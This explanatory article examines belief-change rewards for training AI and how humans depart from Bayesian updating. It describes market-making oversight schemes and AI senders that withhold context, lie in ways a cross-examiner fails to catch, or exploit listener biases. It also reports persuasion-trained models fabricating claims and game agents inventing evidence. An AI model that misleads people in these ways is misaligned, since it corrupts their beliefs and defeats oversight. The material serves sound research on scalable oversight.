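# Rewarding an AI for changing beliefs when people do not update as Bayesians

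## What does it mean to reward an AI for changing someone's beliefs?

A belief-change reward is a training score that depends on how a message changes a person's beliefs. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score commonly comes from people who say which of two answers they prefer, or from a program that checks whether an answer is right. With a belief-change reward, the designer asks the person for a probability before and after the message and computes the score from the difference. The sender is the party that chooses what to say, and the listener (economists say receiver) is the party whose beliefs change.

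Suppose a tenant finds damp on a bathroom wall and asks an AI assistant whether a pipe is leaking behind it. The tenant initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a leak. The assistant, which can read the flat's water meter, replies that the meter kept turning last night with every tap closed. The tenant then raises the estimate to 50 per cent. A belief-change reward is a function of these two estimates, and perhaps also of what a plumber finds behind the wall.

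### Bayes' rule and two measures of change

The 0.2 is the tenant's prior and the 0.5 the posterior. Whether 0.5 is the right place to end up depends on how strongly a turning meter points to a leak. Say that a leak makes the meter turn on 80 per cent of nights, and that without a leak it still turns on 20 per cent of them, because a cistern refills or a neighbour shares the supply. The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, here 4. Bayes' rule, the theorem that fixes how evidence should change a probability, is simplest when written in odds:

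posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The tenant's prior odds were 1 to 4. Multiplying by 4 gives even odds, a probability of 0.5, so the tenant updated as the rule requires. If the meter had stood still, the likelihood ratio would have been 1/4, and the tenant's probability would have fallen to about 0.06.

Information theory supplies two measures of how much has changed. The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) tells how far one probability distribution lies from another, in bits:

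D(posterior ‖ prior) = Σ posterior(w) × log₂ [posterior(w) / prior(w)]

The sum runs over the possible states of the world w, here "leak" and "no leak". The divergence is 0.32 bits for the move from 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.12 bits for the move from 0.2 to 0.06. It is zero only when the belief has not moved, and it can be large when a person ends up less sure than before. For example, the tenant who moved from 0.2 to 0.5 went from being fairly confident that there was no leak to having no idea.

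Mutual information is the average of this divergence over all the messages the sender might send. In the example above, the meter turns on 32 per cent of nights and stands still on the other 68 per cent, so a nightly report carries 0.32 × 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.12 ≈ 0.18 bits about the state of the pipe. Averaging the two posteriors with the same weights gives the prior, 0.2. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and it means that a Bayesian expects the next honest report to leave the belief unchanged on average.

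### Three kinds of reward

Write p for the prior and q for the posterior. Designers have three different things they can pay for.

| Reward | Formula | Value for the tenant's move from 0.2 to 0.5 | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | D(q ‖ p), or simply the distance between q and p | 0.32 bits (or 0.3) | Only the two beliefs |
| Direction | q(c) − p(c), where c is a chosen claim | +0.3 if c is "the pipe leaks" | A claim to push |
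| Accuracy | log₂ q(w\*) − log₂ p(w\*), where w\* is the true state | +1.32 bits if the pipe leaks, −0.68 if it does not | The truth |

The accuracy reward in the table uses the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule. A listener who thinks the chance is 0.5 gets the best expected score by reporting 0.5, and so has no reason to misstate their belief.

An accuracy reward is closest to what a user would want, since it encourages the AI to leave people better informed. Its drawback, shown in the last column, is that somebody has to know the answer or wait for events to reveal it, as when a designer scores readers' forecasts once the outcome is known. For many of the questions people would most like an AI's help with, nobody knows the answer.

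The size reward attracts designers because it seems not to need an answer key. The tenant who now believes 0.5 expects an accuracy reward of +1.32 half the time and −0.68 the other half, which averages to 0.32 bits, the same as the size reward. In general, a size reward in KL form equals the accuracy reward that the listener expects, so the listener's own posterior serves as the answer key. If the posterior is correct, nothing is lost by using it this way, and over many messages the average reward equals the mutual information, so the designer rewards only informativeness. If the posterior is wrong, the designer is scoring the sender against wrong answers.

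Designers choose a direction reward when they are confident about what people should do, for instance that a patient should take a medicine or a donor should give to charity, and want a system that gets them to do it. The reward is not meant to measure how informative the system is.

### AI safety via market making

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) is the clearest proposal to train a system on the size of belief changes. It addresses scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. One model, M, predicts what a human will conclude about a question, and another, Adv (for adversary), writes arguments.

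For a yes-or-no question, M starts round t by outputting a probability p(t) that the human will finally answer yes. Adv then generates an argument. Given this argument, M outputs p(t+1), and Adv's reward for the round is the distance between the two predictions. The rounds continue until M's predictions stop changing. The human then reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, and M's score depends on how closely its predictions matched that probability. After training, the designer discards Adv and keeps M to answer questions.

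Suppose M starts at 0.3 and Adv finds a striking argument for yes that raises the prediction to 0.7. Adv earns 0.4. If the argument has a flaw, Adv now gains most by exposing it, and a rebuttal that takes M back to 0.35 earns Adv another 0.35. M incurs a loss for predicting 0.7, because the human who has read both arguments ends up near 0.35. Over many questions, M should learn to discount flashy arguments on sight, and Adv then gains nothing by making them. Hubinger compares this to a prediction market in which M quotes a price and Adv is a trader who can move it by releasing news. A stable price is one that no available news would shift. At that point, M would report what a person would believe after hearing everything relevant.

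Katja Grace's "How to buy a truth from a liar" earlier proposed a similar scheme, in which you pay an untrusted informant whenever their information changes your mind. Paul Christiano considered this scheme but abandoned it because a liar who plans ahead can earn more by giving the information in small pieces. Hubinger therefore requires Adv to be myopic, meaning that it maximises its reward in the current round and ignores later rounds. He considers this an advantage because an inspector would only have to detect whether a model plans over several steps at all, which he expects to be easier than finding out how far ahead it plans.

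A sender can gain in a single round too, even when the reader follows Bayes' rule. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a reader initially assigns an event a probability of 0.1. One fact raises this to 0.4, but the same fact together with a second that puts it in context raises it only to 0.2. A seller who knows both facts, and whose payment depends on the immediate update, withholds the second.

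Their remedy extends market making beyond yes-or-no questions. Further copies of the model may add information, and each contribution is scored only at the end, in light of everything said. In the example, the final reader believes 0.2. Under the logarithmic score, measured against that final belief, moving the forecast from 0.1 to 0.4 scores about −0.07 bits, and correcting it from 0.4 to 0.2 scores +0.13. The copy that supplies the context now receives a higher reward than the copy that left it out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also show that the method fails when an argument refuting a true claim is easy to produce but the counter-refutation is hard to produce, because the true claim then never gets made.

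The main objection to market making and its generalisation is that both take the human's final view as the standard, and a bad argument may convince people more than any good one. M would then settle on the wrong answer and stay there, since nothing Adv could write would shift it. Hubinger concedes that this could happen, and notes that market making inherits the problem from debate, an older proposal in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. He thinks market making handles it somewhat better, because it looks for a view that survives all potentially convincing arguments, while debate tests only the two that the debaters pick.

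Hubinger's further reply is cross-examination, in which each argument comes with a snapshot of the version of Adv that wrote it. The next version can question the snapshot and inspect its internal workings. If the earlier version knew that its argument was false, the later one can show this to the human, which shifts M's prediction a long way and so earns a large reward. In the limit, Adv should have no incentive to lie, or at least, in Hubinger's words, to lie "in a way which will be caught".

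Cross-examination works fairly well against lies, but less well against arguments that contain no lie. If an argument relies on a vivid but unrepresentative case, or a true fact that flatters what the human already thinks, a cross-examiner has no lie to find in the snapshot. The rebuttal then has to persuade the human, and it will be too weak if the human gives the first argument too much weight. An early argument might even persuade the human not to read the rest. The process also may never settle, since for every answer there may be a further argument that changes the human's mind.

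Experiments so far provide little evidence on these points. Holmes (2024) built a toy version without the reinforcement learning step in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran complete rounds on 16 models. Each model played both market-maker and trader, and no human took part. They prompted the trader to give arguments that would shift the market-maker's probability as far as possible. A run stopped after ten judgements, or once the last three were within 0.2 of each other. They measured success by whether the last judgement was right more often than the first.

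Accuracy often improved. Models of the Qwen family gained an average of about 6 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and about 10 on a set of questions about justice. The GPT and Llama families gained 3 and 5 points respectively on TruthfulQA but lost about 1 point on the justice questions, and OpenAI's two open-weight models got worse on four of the five tests. These changes are measured against each model's first answer, so some of the gain may come from having more rounds to reconsider. More importantly, nobody trained the trader on the reward. Gho and colleagues assume good faith on both sides and did not test a deceptive trader, which is the case the objection is about.

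### What researchers use already

Rewards for the size of a belief change have been used in automated science. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates hypotheses about a dataset and tests them by writing and running code. A language model serves as the listener. The system prompts it repeatedly to say whether a hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the test result, and builds a prior and a posterior from the proportions of yes answers. The KL divergence between them is the "Bayesian surprise", and a hypothesis counts as a find when the average belief also crosses 0.5. The finds steer the search toward promising areas but are not used to retrain the model. Over 21 datasets, the number of surprising results was 5 to 29 per cent higher than with rival search methods, and about two-thirds of them also surprised human experts. This setting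 is much safer than one where the sender composes the evidence in words, because the listener responds to the output of a statistical test.

Direction rewards are in use for training proper. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, have a small model practise on a simulated listener, a larger language model with a hidden psychological profile. After each turn they put three yes-or-no questions to a copy of the conversation, one of them whether the listener feels more open to the proposal than before. They take the probability of yes minus the probability of no and average the three into a belief score B(t). The reward for the turn is

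[B(t) − B(t−1)] / 2

Liu and colleagues reward the change in the score because rewarding its level would credit the persuader with receptiveness that was there from the start. The rewards also add up to half the difference between the last score and the first, however long the conversation, so the persuader cannot get a larger total by stretching it out. None of the three questions concerns a fact, so the score tracks a mood of agreement, which may or may not accompany a belief.

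Other work uses the plain form of the reward, which is the listener's final belief minus the initial one. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model this way and reports that fabricated claims rose more than fourfold. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), human persuaders worked under the same incentive, receiving a dollar for every twenty percentage points they moved a partner in the assigned direction, up to five dollars.

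Accuracy rewards are used mostly in games, where the environment has the correct answer. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trains models on a version of Among Us, in which a crew has to find an impostor. After each message, the environment queries the surviving crew members on whom they would vote for, and rewards the speaker by the change in the total probability they give to the real impostor. Together with training in how to interpret messages, this reward doubled the crew's win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The speakers also sometimes made up evidence against the real impostor, which the reward doesn't penalize because it depends only on how accurate the listeners' beliefs become.

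In *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), a study of how artificial agents come to name colours, the reward is the log-probability the listener assigns to the colour the speaker meant, not how much that value changed. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) gives players one reward for reading the others correctly and a separate one for changing what the others believe or do.

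In all of these training runs, the listener is a model. Rewarding an AI for how much it changes human readers' beliefs, as market making would in effect do, is still only a proposal.

Somewhere between a measurement and a reward lie attempts to score how much information a conversation conveys. He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain*, start from an ideal quantity, the fall in uncertainty about whatever the user needs to know:

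H(W | question) − H(W | question, answers so far)

H is entropy, the uncertainty of a distribution in bits, and W is the state of the world that matters to the question. Averaged over possible answers, this is the mutual information between the answers and W. Since nobody can compute it for free text, He and colleagues turn each sentence into a vector and use it to reduce a modelled uncertainty along the vector's direction. The reduction is larger if the sentence is relevant to the question and smaller if earlier sentences pointed the same way. The score needs no reference answers and agreed with human preferences between dialogues in 66 to 84 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. It explicitly leaves out factual correctness, and the reduction depends on what a sentence is about, not on whether it is true. No sentence can increase the modelled uncertainty, although the report of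 the turning meter increased the tenant's uncertainty.

Chen, Lau and Frermann (2026), in *CIG*, stay closer to human judgement. They keep a running memory of the claims made in a debate or public meeting and rate each contribution against it for novelty, relevance and breadth of implication. Novelty and relevance account for most of what human raters regard as informative, but a false claim can be both new and relevant.

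A reward for belief change favors different answers than the usual reward for user approval does. A reward for the size of the change gives nothing to an answer that repeats what the user already thinks, even if it pleases them, and can give a high score to a correction that annoys them. To that extent, it discourages flattery. But approval and belief change both depend on a person's reaction to a text, so both rewards share the weaknesses of that reaction. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's analysis, a rater who reads an answer before scoring it judges it by what she believes just after reading, so missing context inflates her rating just as it inflates a belief-change reward.

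### What a "Bayesian listener" has to get right

The case for these rewards usually assumes a Bayesian listener, which means more than someone who follows Bayes' rule. In *Bayesian Persuasion?*, the economist Tadepalli (2022) asked whether a standard economic model, in which a biased expert informs a judge who updates by Bayes' rule, could help people learn from persuasive AI. Charlie Steiner replied that an AI's moves might cause the judge to do something other than Bayesian updating. Eric Neyman pointed out that the model needs a list of all possible states of the world in advance and assumes the expert is truthful, when getting the truth out of the AI is the harder problem. Such replies involve three separate requirements, and the tenant can fail any of them.

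The first is the rule itself, which requires the tenant to multiply the odds by exactly 4 when the likelihood ratio is 4.

Someone can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach a poor estimate because their prior was wrong. A tenant who starts at 0.2 and updates without error arrives at 0.5. But if only one damp wall in fifty hides a leak, the tenant should have started at 0.02 and ended near 0.08. Priors can also become outdated. According to *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026), AutoDiscovery tests every hypothesis against the beliefs its model had at the start and ignores what the search has found since. A result can therefore count as surprising even when earlier results had already made it likely. Theoretical work often avoids the problem by assumption, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh do when they give all parties a common prior.

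Last, the listener needs a correct model of the speaker. The likelihood ratio of 4 holds for an assistant that reads the meter on one night and reports whatever it shows. Suppose instead that the assistant looked at seven nights and mentioned one on which the meter turned. The chance of finding at least one such night is 79 per cent without a leak and almost 100 per cent with one, so the report, though true, has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 and should move the tenant from 0.2 to 0.24. To discount it properly, the tenant has to know the assistant's signalling scheme, which is the probability that it sends each message in each state of the world. The economists' model assumes the listener knows this scheme, but someone reading a chatbot's answer mostly has to guess. A tenant who wrongly assumes the assistant checked only one night moves to 0.5. A size or direction reward depends only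 on the two reported beliefs, so it is the same for this move as for one produced by an honest report.

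## How do people depart from Bayes' rule?

In the 1960s, psychologists began measuring how people revise probabilities, mostly with urns, card decks and other devices that let them calculate the correct answer. People rarely give that answer. They usually move in the right direction, but how far they move depends on the strength of the evidence, what they already believed, and perhaps what they would like to be true.

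Suppose that, some days after the meter reading, the tenant puts the chance of a leak at 0.70. The tenant hopes there is a leak, because the landlord would pay for a burst pipe but not for damp caused by keeping the windows shut. At the assistant's suggestion, the tenant airs the bathroom for a week, and the wall dries. If the wall was twice as likely to dry without a leak as with one, the odds on a leak fall from 7:3 to 7:6, and a Bayesian tenant would now put the chance of a leak at 0.54.

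### Conservatism and neglect of the prior

One urn of poker chips is 70 per cent red and another is 70 per cent blue. Somebody picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, eight red and four blue. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red urn at 70 or 80 per cent, but the correct figure is 97 per cent. The psychologist Ward Edwards, who used this example in 1968, used the term conservatism for this pattern, in which people revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough.

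The linear rule is the simplest formal description. The listener stops part of the way to the correct answer:

new belief = (1 − w) × prior + w × Bayesian posterior

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1, no longer a state of the world. With w = 0.5, the tenant's belief stops at 0.62, halfway between 0.70 and 0.54. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule, among others, to make language models imitate human listeners.

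Most experimenters prefer a rule that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980, partly because they can estimate it with an ordinary regression:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

Bayes' rule is the case a = b = 1. A listener underweights the evidence when b is below 1 and the prior when a is below 1. *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) shows that such a listener behaves like someone who applies Bayes' rule correctly to distorted inputs. In Edwards's problem the prior odds are even, so a has no effect, and answers of 70 to 80 per cent imply that b is between 0.25 and 0.41.

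Dozens of such experiments have found conservatism. Across 16 papers, the pooled estimate of b for problems with even prior odds is 0.20, or 0.38 where participants earned money for accuracy. People discount large samples most heavily. For a single draw, the average b is 0.70, and with payment it is 0.86, which is close to Bayes' rule. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) quotes a survey of the field that calls under-inference "by far the dominant direction of bias".

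People also underweight the prior, a tendency psychologists call base-rate neglect. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky (1992) told participants that one of two hypotheses had a prior probability of 90 per cent, then described a sample of ten draws. When the sample split five to five, and so carried no information, the median answer was 60 per cent. In Grether's terms, a was about 0.18. The same person can show both conservatism and base-rate neglect, so someone who underweights the evidence can still change their belief too much.

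### Anchoring

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number that came up, then asked them to estimate the percentage. Participants who saw the wheel stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25 per cent, and those who saw it stop at 65 gave a median estimate of 45 per cent. Paying for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

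This is anchoring, in which a number or belief that happens to be in mind pulls the answer toward itself. The anchored rule is the linear rule with the prior replaced by the anchor:

new belief = (1 − w) × anchor + w × Bayesian posterior

If the two groups would otherwise have given the same estimate, the rule fits their answers with w = 0.64 and an unanchored estimate of about 34 per cent. Suppose the tenant has a plumber's leaflet claiming that nine in ten damp walls hide a leak. With an anchor of 0.9 and w = 0.8, the tenant's estimate after the wall dries is 0.61.

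Unlike a listener who follows the linear rule, an anchored listener may change their belief when a message carries no information, and may go past the Bayesian answer. For example, if the airing had proved nothing either way, the tenant with the leaflet would still have moved from 0.70 to 0.74.

Anchoring is among the best-replicated findings in psychology. When Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 classic effects with more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples, the anchoring effects were among the largest. But in the incentivised online experiments in *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026), false figures changed beliefs little or not at all, while false stories had a substantial lingering effect. A sender that writes prose may therefore anchor beliefs more effectively with an anecdote than with a number.

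### Confirmation bias

A conservative listener discounts all evidence alike. A listener with confirmation bias discounts or misreads mainly the evidence against what they already believe.

Rabin and Schrag's *First Impressions Matter* (1999) gives the standard model of confirmation bias. A listener starts undecided between two hypotheses and receives a series of equally strong messages. Once the listener leans toward one hypothesis, they misread each contrary message as a supporting one with probability q, without noticing. They then apply Bayes' rule correctly to the messages as they understood them.

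The tenant in this model either reads the dry wall correctly and ends with a 0.54 belief in a leak, or, with probability q, misreads it as a sign of a leak and ends at 0.82. For instance, the tenant might reason that the wall dried only because the leak is intermittent, as one would expect from an old pipe. If q is above about 0.57, contrary evidence on average raises the belief it should lower.

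Repeated messages make this worse. Suppose there is no leak, but the tenant has come to believe in one. Each message has a strength of 2 to 1, so two-thirds of them point away from a leak and one-third point toward it. The tenant counts that third as support for a leak, and also misreads a share q of the other two-thirds as support. If q exceeds one-quarter, the tenant sees more than half of the messages as support, and there is some chance that the tenant ends up nearly certain of a leak, however much evidence arrives. Rabin and Schrag also show that such a listener always gives the favoured hypothesis a higher probability than is correct.

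In the best-known experiment, which predates the model, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) recruited 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty and gave them two studies on deterrence that reached opposite conclusions. Each side found flaws in the study it disliked, and by the end both sides reported that their attitudes had become more extreme. Other researchers have tried to replicate this with political, personal and commercial beliefs, not always successfully. The effect tends to appear when participants report how much their beliefs have changed, but to vanish when experimenters compare the beliefs participants state before and after seeing the evidence, which is the comparison a belief-change reward uses.

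Urn experiments give cleaner evidence because the meaning of a red chip is not open to dispute. Gary Charness and Chetan Dave (2017) showed participants six draws, one at a time, and paid them for accuracy. Each draw pointed to the right urn 70 per cent of the time. Participants updated too much on draws that agreed with their current belief and too little on draws that did not. Fifty years earlier, Gordon Pitz and colleagues had found behaviour closer to Rabin and Schrag's model. After a single contrary draw, many participants did not revise their belief at all, or revised it as if the draw had supported it.

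Even here the evidence is mixed. Of three experiments in economics that tested for the bias, only Charness and Dave's found it. Pitz reported in 1969 that it almost disappeared when participants could no longer see their previous answer, which suggests that they were reluctant to change a number they had committed to. If so, a system that asks users for a probability and leaves it on the screen while they read could produce some of the bias itself. But another experiment from the same year found that stating a belief after every draw made no difference to people's final beliefs.

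The bias is probably stronger when the evidence is ambiguous, which draws from an urn are not. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues studied clients' first impressions of financial advisers. Their results support models in which people with limited memory use unclear signals to reinforce what they currently think. Most of what a chatbot writes is closer to this ambiguous kind of evidence.

### Motivated reasoning

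Motivated reasoning is a bias toward conclusions that a person wants to be true. It often coincides with confirmation bias, since people tend to believe what suits them, but the two have opposite effects when someone expects bad news. Suppose a patient dreads a serious diagnosis and thinks it likely. Confirmation bias would lead the patient to give a reassuring test result too little weight, while motivated reasoning would lead them to give it too much.

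Economists usually model this by letting b depend on whether the news is welcome. The tenant wants a leak, so the dry wall is unwelcome. If b is 1 for welcome news and 0.5 for unwelcome news, the tenant ends at 0.62. Cheng and colleagues use a version of the linear rule in which the listener chooses a new w for each message, weighing the comfort of staying near the old belief against a penalty for departing from Bayes' rule. Dominiak and colleagues use another variant, in which the listener blends the real prior with a wished-for belief and then updates the blend by Bayes' rule. If the tenant gives equal weight to the real prior of 0.70 and a wished-for belief of 0.90, the tenant ends at 0.67.

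David Eil and Justin Rao (2011) tested for the bias with news about people's own intelligence and looks. Participants took an IQ test, or had others rate their attractiveness, and then estimated their rank in a group of ten. The experimenters told them truthfully whether they ranked above or below a randomly chosen member of the group, and repeated this with other members. After good news, people revised their estimates much as Bayes' rule requires. After bad news, they revised erratically and took little account of how strong the signal was. In a control condition, where participants estimated the rank of a number on a card, whether the news was good or bad made no difference.

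In politics, the standard reference is Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006), who had students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students rated arguments on their own side as stronger and spent longer on the opposing ones, arguing against them. When they could choose what to read, they tended to choose arguments from their own side. Their attitudes became more extreme, especially among those who knew most about politics.

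The evidence for this bias is the least settled of the four. Markus Möbius and colleagues also found that people respond more to good news about their IQ than to bad. But Alexander Coutts (2019) compared news about people's abilities, their earnings and neutral facts, and found the same departures from Bayes' rule in all three. An asymmetry that appears with neutral facts cannot come from wishful thinking. Taber and Lodge's students may also have rejected the opposing arguments for reasons other than desire, and the same objection applies to much of the political evidence.

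### Overconfidence

Don Moore and Paul Healy (2008) pointed out that researchers used the word "overconfidence" for three different things: overestimating one's own performance, wrongly thinking oneself better than others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are correct, which they call overprecision. They gave participants short trivia quizzes. On hard quizzes, people overestimated their scores but thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores but thought they had done better than others. Only overprecision appeared consistently. When researchers ask people for ranges that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time, the ranges often contain it less than half the time. When people instead choose an answer and say how sure they are, they can be underconfident if the questions are easy.

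Grether's rule can express overprecision in two ways, with opposite effects. A tenant who is too sure of the prior, with a = 1.5, is harder to persuade and ends at 0.64 after the wall dries. One who is too sure of what a dry wall proves, with b = 2, is easier to persuade and falls to 0.37.

Few experiments vary how sure people are of their prior while holding the prior itself fixed. Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* by showing participants grids of 100 black and white squares. The proportion of white squares was the prior probability that a "project" was a success. Some grids stayed on screen for a quarter of a second, others for up to 30 seconds, which was long enough to count the squares. Participants then received a test result that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time, and earned three dollars for an answer within three percentage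 points of the correct one.

A Bayesian's average answer depends on the average prior but not on how sure the person is of it. But when participants had been able to count the squares, they gave the prior more weight and the test result less, and under-reacted more. Every participant did the short displays first, so practice or fatigue may account for part of the difference. Chan and colleagues also found that participants were overconfident in their ability to update.

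The value a = 1.5 is an illustration, not an estimate. In urn experiments, a is nearly always below 1. People may hold on harder to priors they formed themselves over years than to a number they read off a screen, but urn experiments cannot show this.

### The same tenant under each rule

The table gives the tenant's final belief under each rule after the dry wall, after a message that carries no information, and after a message that favours a leak by 2 to 1. The starting belief is 0.70 in every case.

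| Rule | 2 to 1 against a leak | No information | 2 to 1 for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Linear, w = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Anchored at 0.9, w = 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Confirmation bias | 0.54, or 0.82 if misread | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Motivated, b = 0.5 for unwelcome news | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Overconfident prior, a = 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Base-rate neglect, a = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

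After the dry wall, four of the six biased tenants give answers between 0.61 and 0.64. You can't tell from that answer alone whether a tenant was cautious, anchored, hopeful or stubborn. The answers in the other two columns distinguish most of these cases, which is why experimenters give the same person evidence of different strengths and in both directions. Experimenters also need to know the correct answer, which they seldom do outside the laboratory.

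### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Many people seem to jump to conclusions, which is odd if people mostly under-react to evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that almost all the urn experiments had used fairly strong evidence. In every study they reviewed, a single draw pointed to the right urn at least 60 per cent of the time.

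The experiment therefore also included weaker evidence. The 500 participants knew that a computer had picked one of two card decks at random. One deck had more spades and the other more diamonds, in proportions that varied from round to round. Each participant saw the suit of one card and stated the probability of each deck. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, so the proportions were awkward to work out.

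Let S be the strength of a message, defined as the absolute value of the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The average participant behaved as if the strength were

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

This is the same as a Grether rule in which b equals 0.88 × S^(−0.24) instead of a constant. For a card that favours one deck by 51 to 49, b is about 1.9. It is 0.96 for evidence of 2 to 1, 0.81 for 4 to 1 and 0.68 for 20 to 1. People over-infer from messages that point to the truth less than about 64 per cent of the time, and under-infer from more reliable ones.

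By this estimate, an average listener would respond almost correctly to the dry wall, ending within a percentage point of 0.54. The same listener would have under-reacted to the original meter reading, which had a likelihood ratio of 4, moving from 0.20 to 0.44 instead of 0.50. The 51-to-49 card should move a person from 50 to 51 per cent but moves them to about 52. That is about twice the correct change, but only about one percentage point too far. Such errors add up to a large one only if there are many weak messages.

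Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people know which direction a message should move their beliefs but have only a rough idea of its strength. People therefore pull their estimate of its strength toward a moderate value, which is too high for weak evidence and too low for strong evidence. Some other results fit this explanation. The effect was larger among participants whose answers were more erratic, among those who did worse on a test of careful reasoning, and in earlier rounds. When both decks had the same composition, so that the card carried no information, 96 per cent of participants stayed at 50 per cent.

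The result also held outside the original design. A second experiment with unequal priors gave the same pattern and only slight base-rate neglect (a was around 0.98), far less than Griffin and Tversky found. In a third, 500 basketball fans judged a team's chances as a game unfolded. They over-reacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence about the result, and under-reacted to those in the last. Betting odds on about 260,000 sporting events and some twenty years of stock-index option prices show a similar pattern, moving too much while the outcome is far off and too little when it is near. In the working-paper version, Augenblick and colleagues also let participants pay for cards, and the participants bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones.

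Factors other than the strength of the evidence also matter. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) finds that people over-react when the setting is complex or the signals are noisy, and under-react when the setting is simple and the signals are precise. In its experiments, people under-reacted when there were two possible states and over-reacted when there were more. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) shows that people who overlook several features of a problem at once can over-react to both weak and strong evidence.

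Whether people under-react or over-react can also depend on what they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave participants the same signals and asked some questions about the underlying state and others about future outcomes. Participants under-reacted when inferring the state and over-reacted when forecasting. The tenant might therefore respond too little to a message if the designer asks "Is the pipe leaking?" and too much if the designer asks "How damp will the wall be next month?"

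### Biased, or Bayesian with different beliefs?

Two Bayesians who agree on what evidence means cannot move in opposite directions when they see it, since both multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio. This is why Lord and his colleagues took the growing split over the death penalty as a sign of bias. But people often disagree about what evidence means, and may have good reasons to. Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra (2018) describe someone who believes studies with right-wing conclusions tend to be politically motivated. That person will have discounted evidence for deterrence in the past, which helps explain why they oppose the death penalty now, and they will discount the new study for the same reason. The two sides can therefore move further apart even if everyone follows Bayes' rule.

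Trust in the sender works the same way. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, shows that if a sender always wants the same response and can say anything without penalty, a Bayesian listener ignores the sender. Suppose the tenant has not watched the wall but relies on a report from an assistant that the landlord provides. The tenant thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the assistant is honest, and a one-third chance that it would report a dry wall whatever happened. An honest assistant would report a dry wall with probability one-third if there is a leak and two-thirds if there is not. The likelihood ratio of a dry report is therefore 5 to 7, instead of the 1 to 2 it would be if the tenant were sure the assistant was honest. A Bayesian tenant then ends at 0.625, almost the same as the motivated tenant's 0.62.

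Different priors cause similar confusion. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer note that, with two states and two possible messages, a listener whose prior differs from the observer's always seems to over-react to one of the messages, even if the listener updates correctly.

In separate work on political beliefs, Little goes further. Under one natural definition, a motivated reasoner is indistinguishable from a Bayesian with a different prior. Suppose that wanting a leak multiplies the tenant's odds by some number m, whatever the evidence. The tenant then states odds of m × 7/3 before the wall dries and m × 7/6 after. The odds have halved, as Bayes' rule requires, so the revision does not reveal the wish. Only the level of the belief is wrong, and an observer cannot detect that without knowing what the tenant should have believed at the start.

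Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand make a related criticism of the experiments. A typical study randomly assigns people to read a text that suits their party or one that does not. The text that suits the party usually also fits its members' prior beliefs and comes from sources they trust, so any of these could explain a higher rating. In three studies, Tappin and colleagues measured people's prior beliefs on the question and adjusted for them. Party identity still affected how people judged the evidence. More sophisticated thinkers were not more partisan, although earlier work had suggested they were. They relied more heavily on their prior beliefs, which a Bayesian might also do.

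These objections are weak against the urn and card experiments, where the experimenter states the prior and the likelihoods and has no stake in the answer. They therefore do little to undermine the findings on conservatism, base-rate neglect and the difference in how people respond to weak and strong evidence. The same is true of anchoring on a wheel of fortune, because people have no reason to trust the wheel as a source about the United Nations. The objections are strongest against the findings on motivated reasoning about politics and the attitude studies that psychologists usually cite for confirmation bias.

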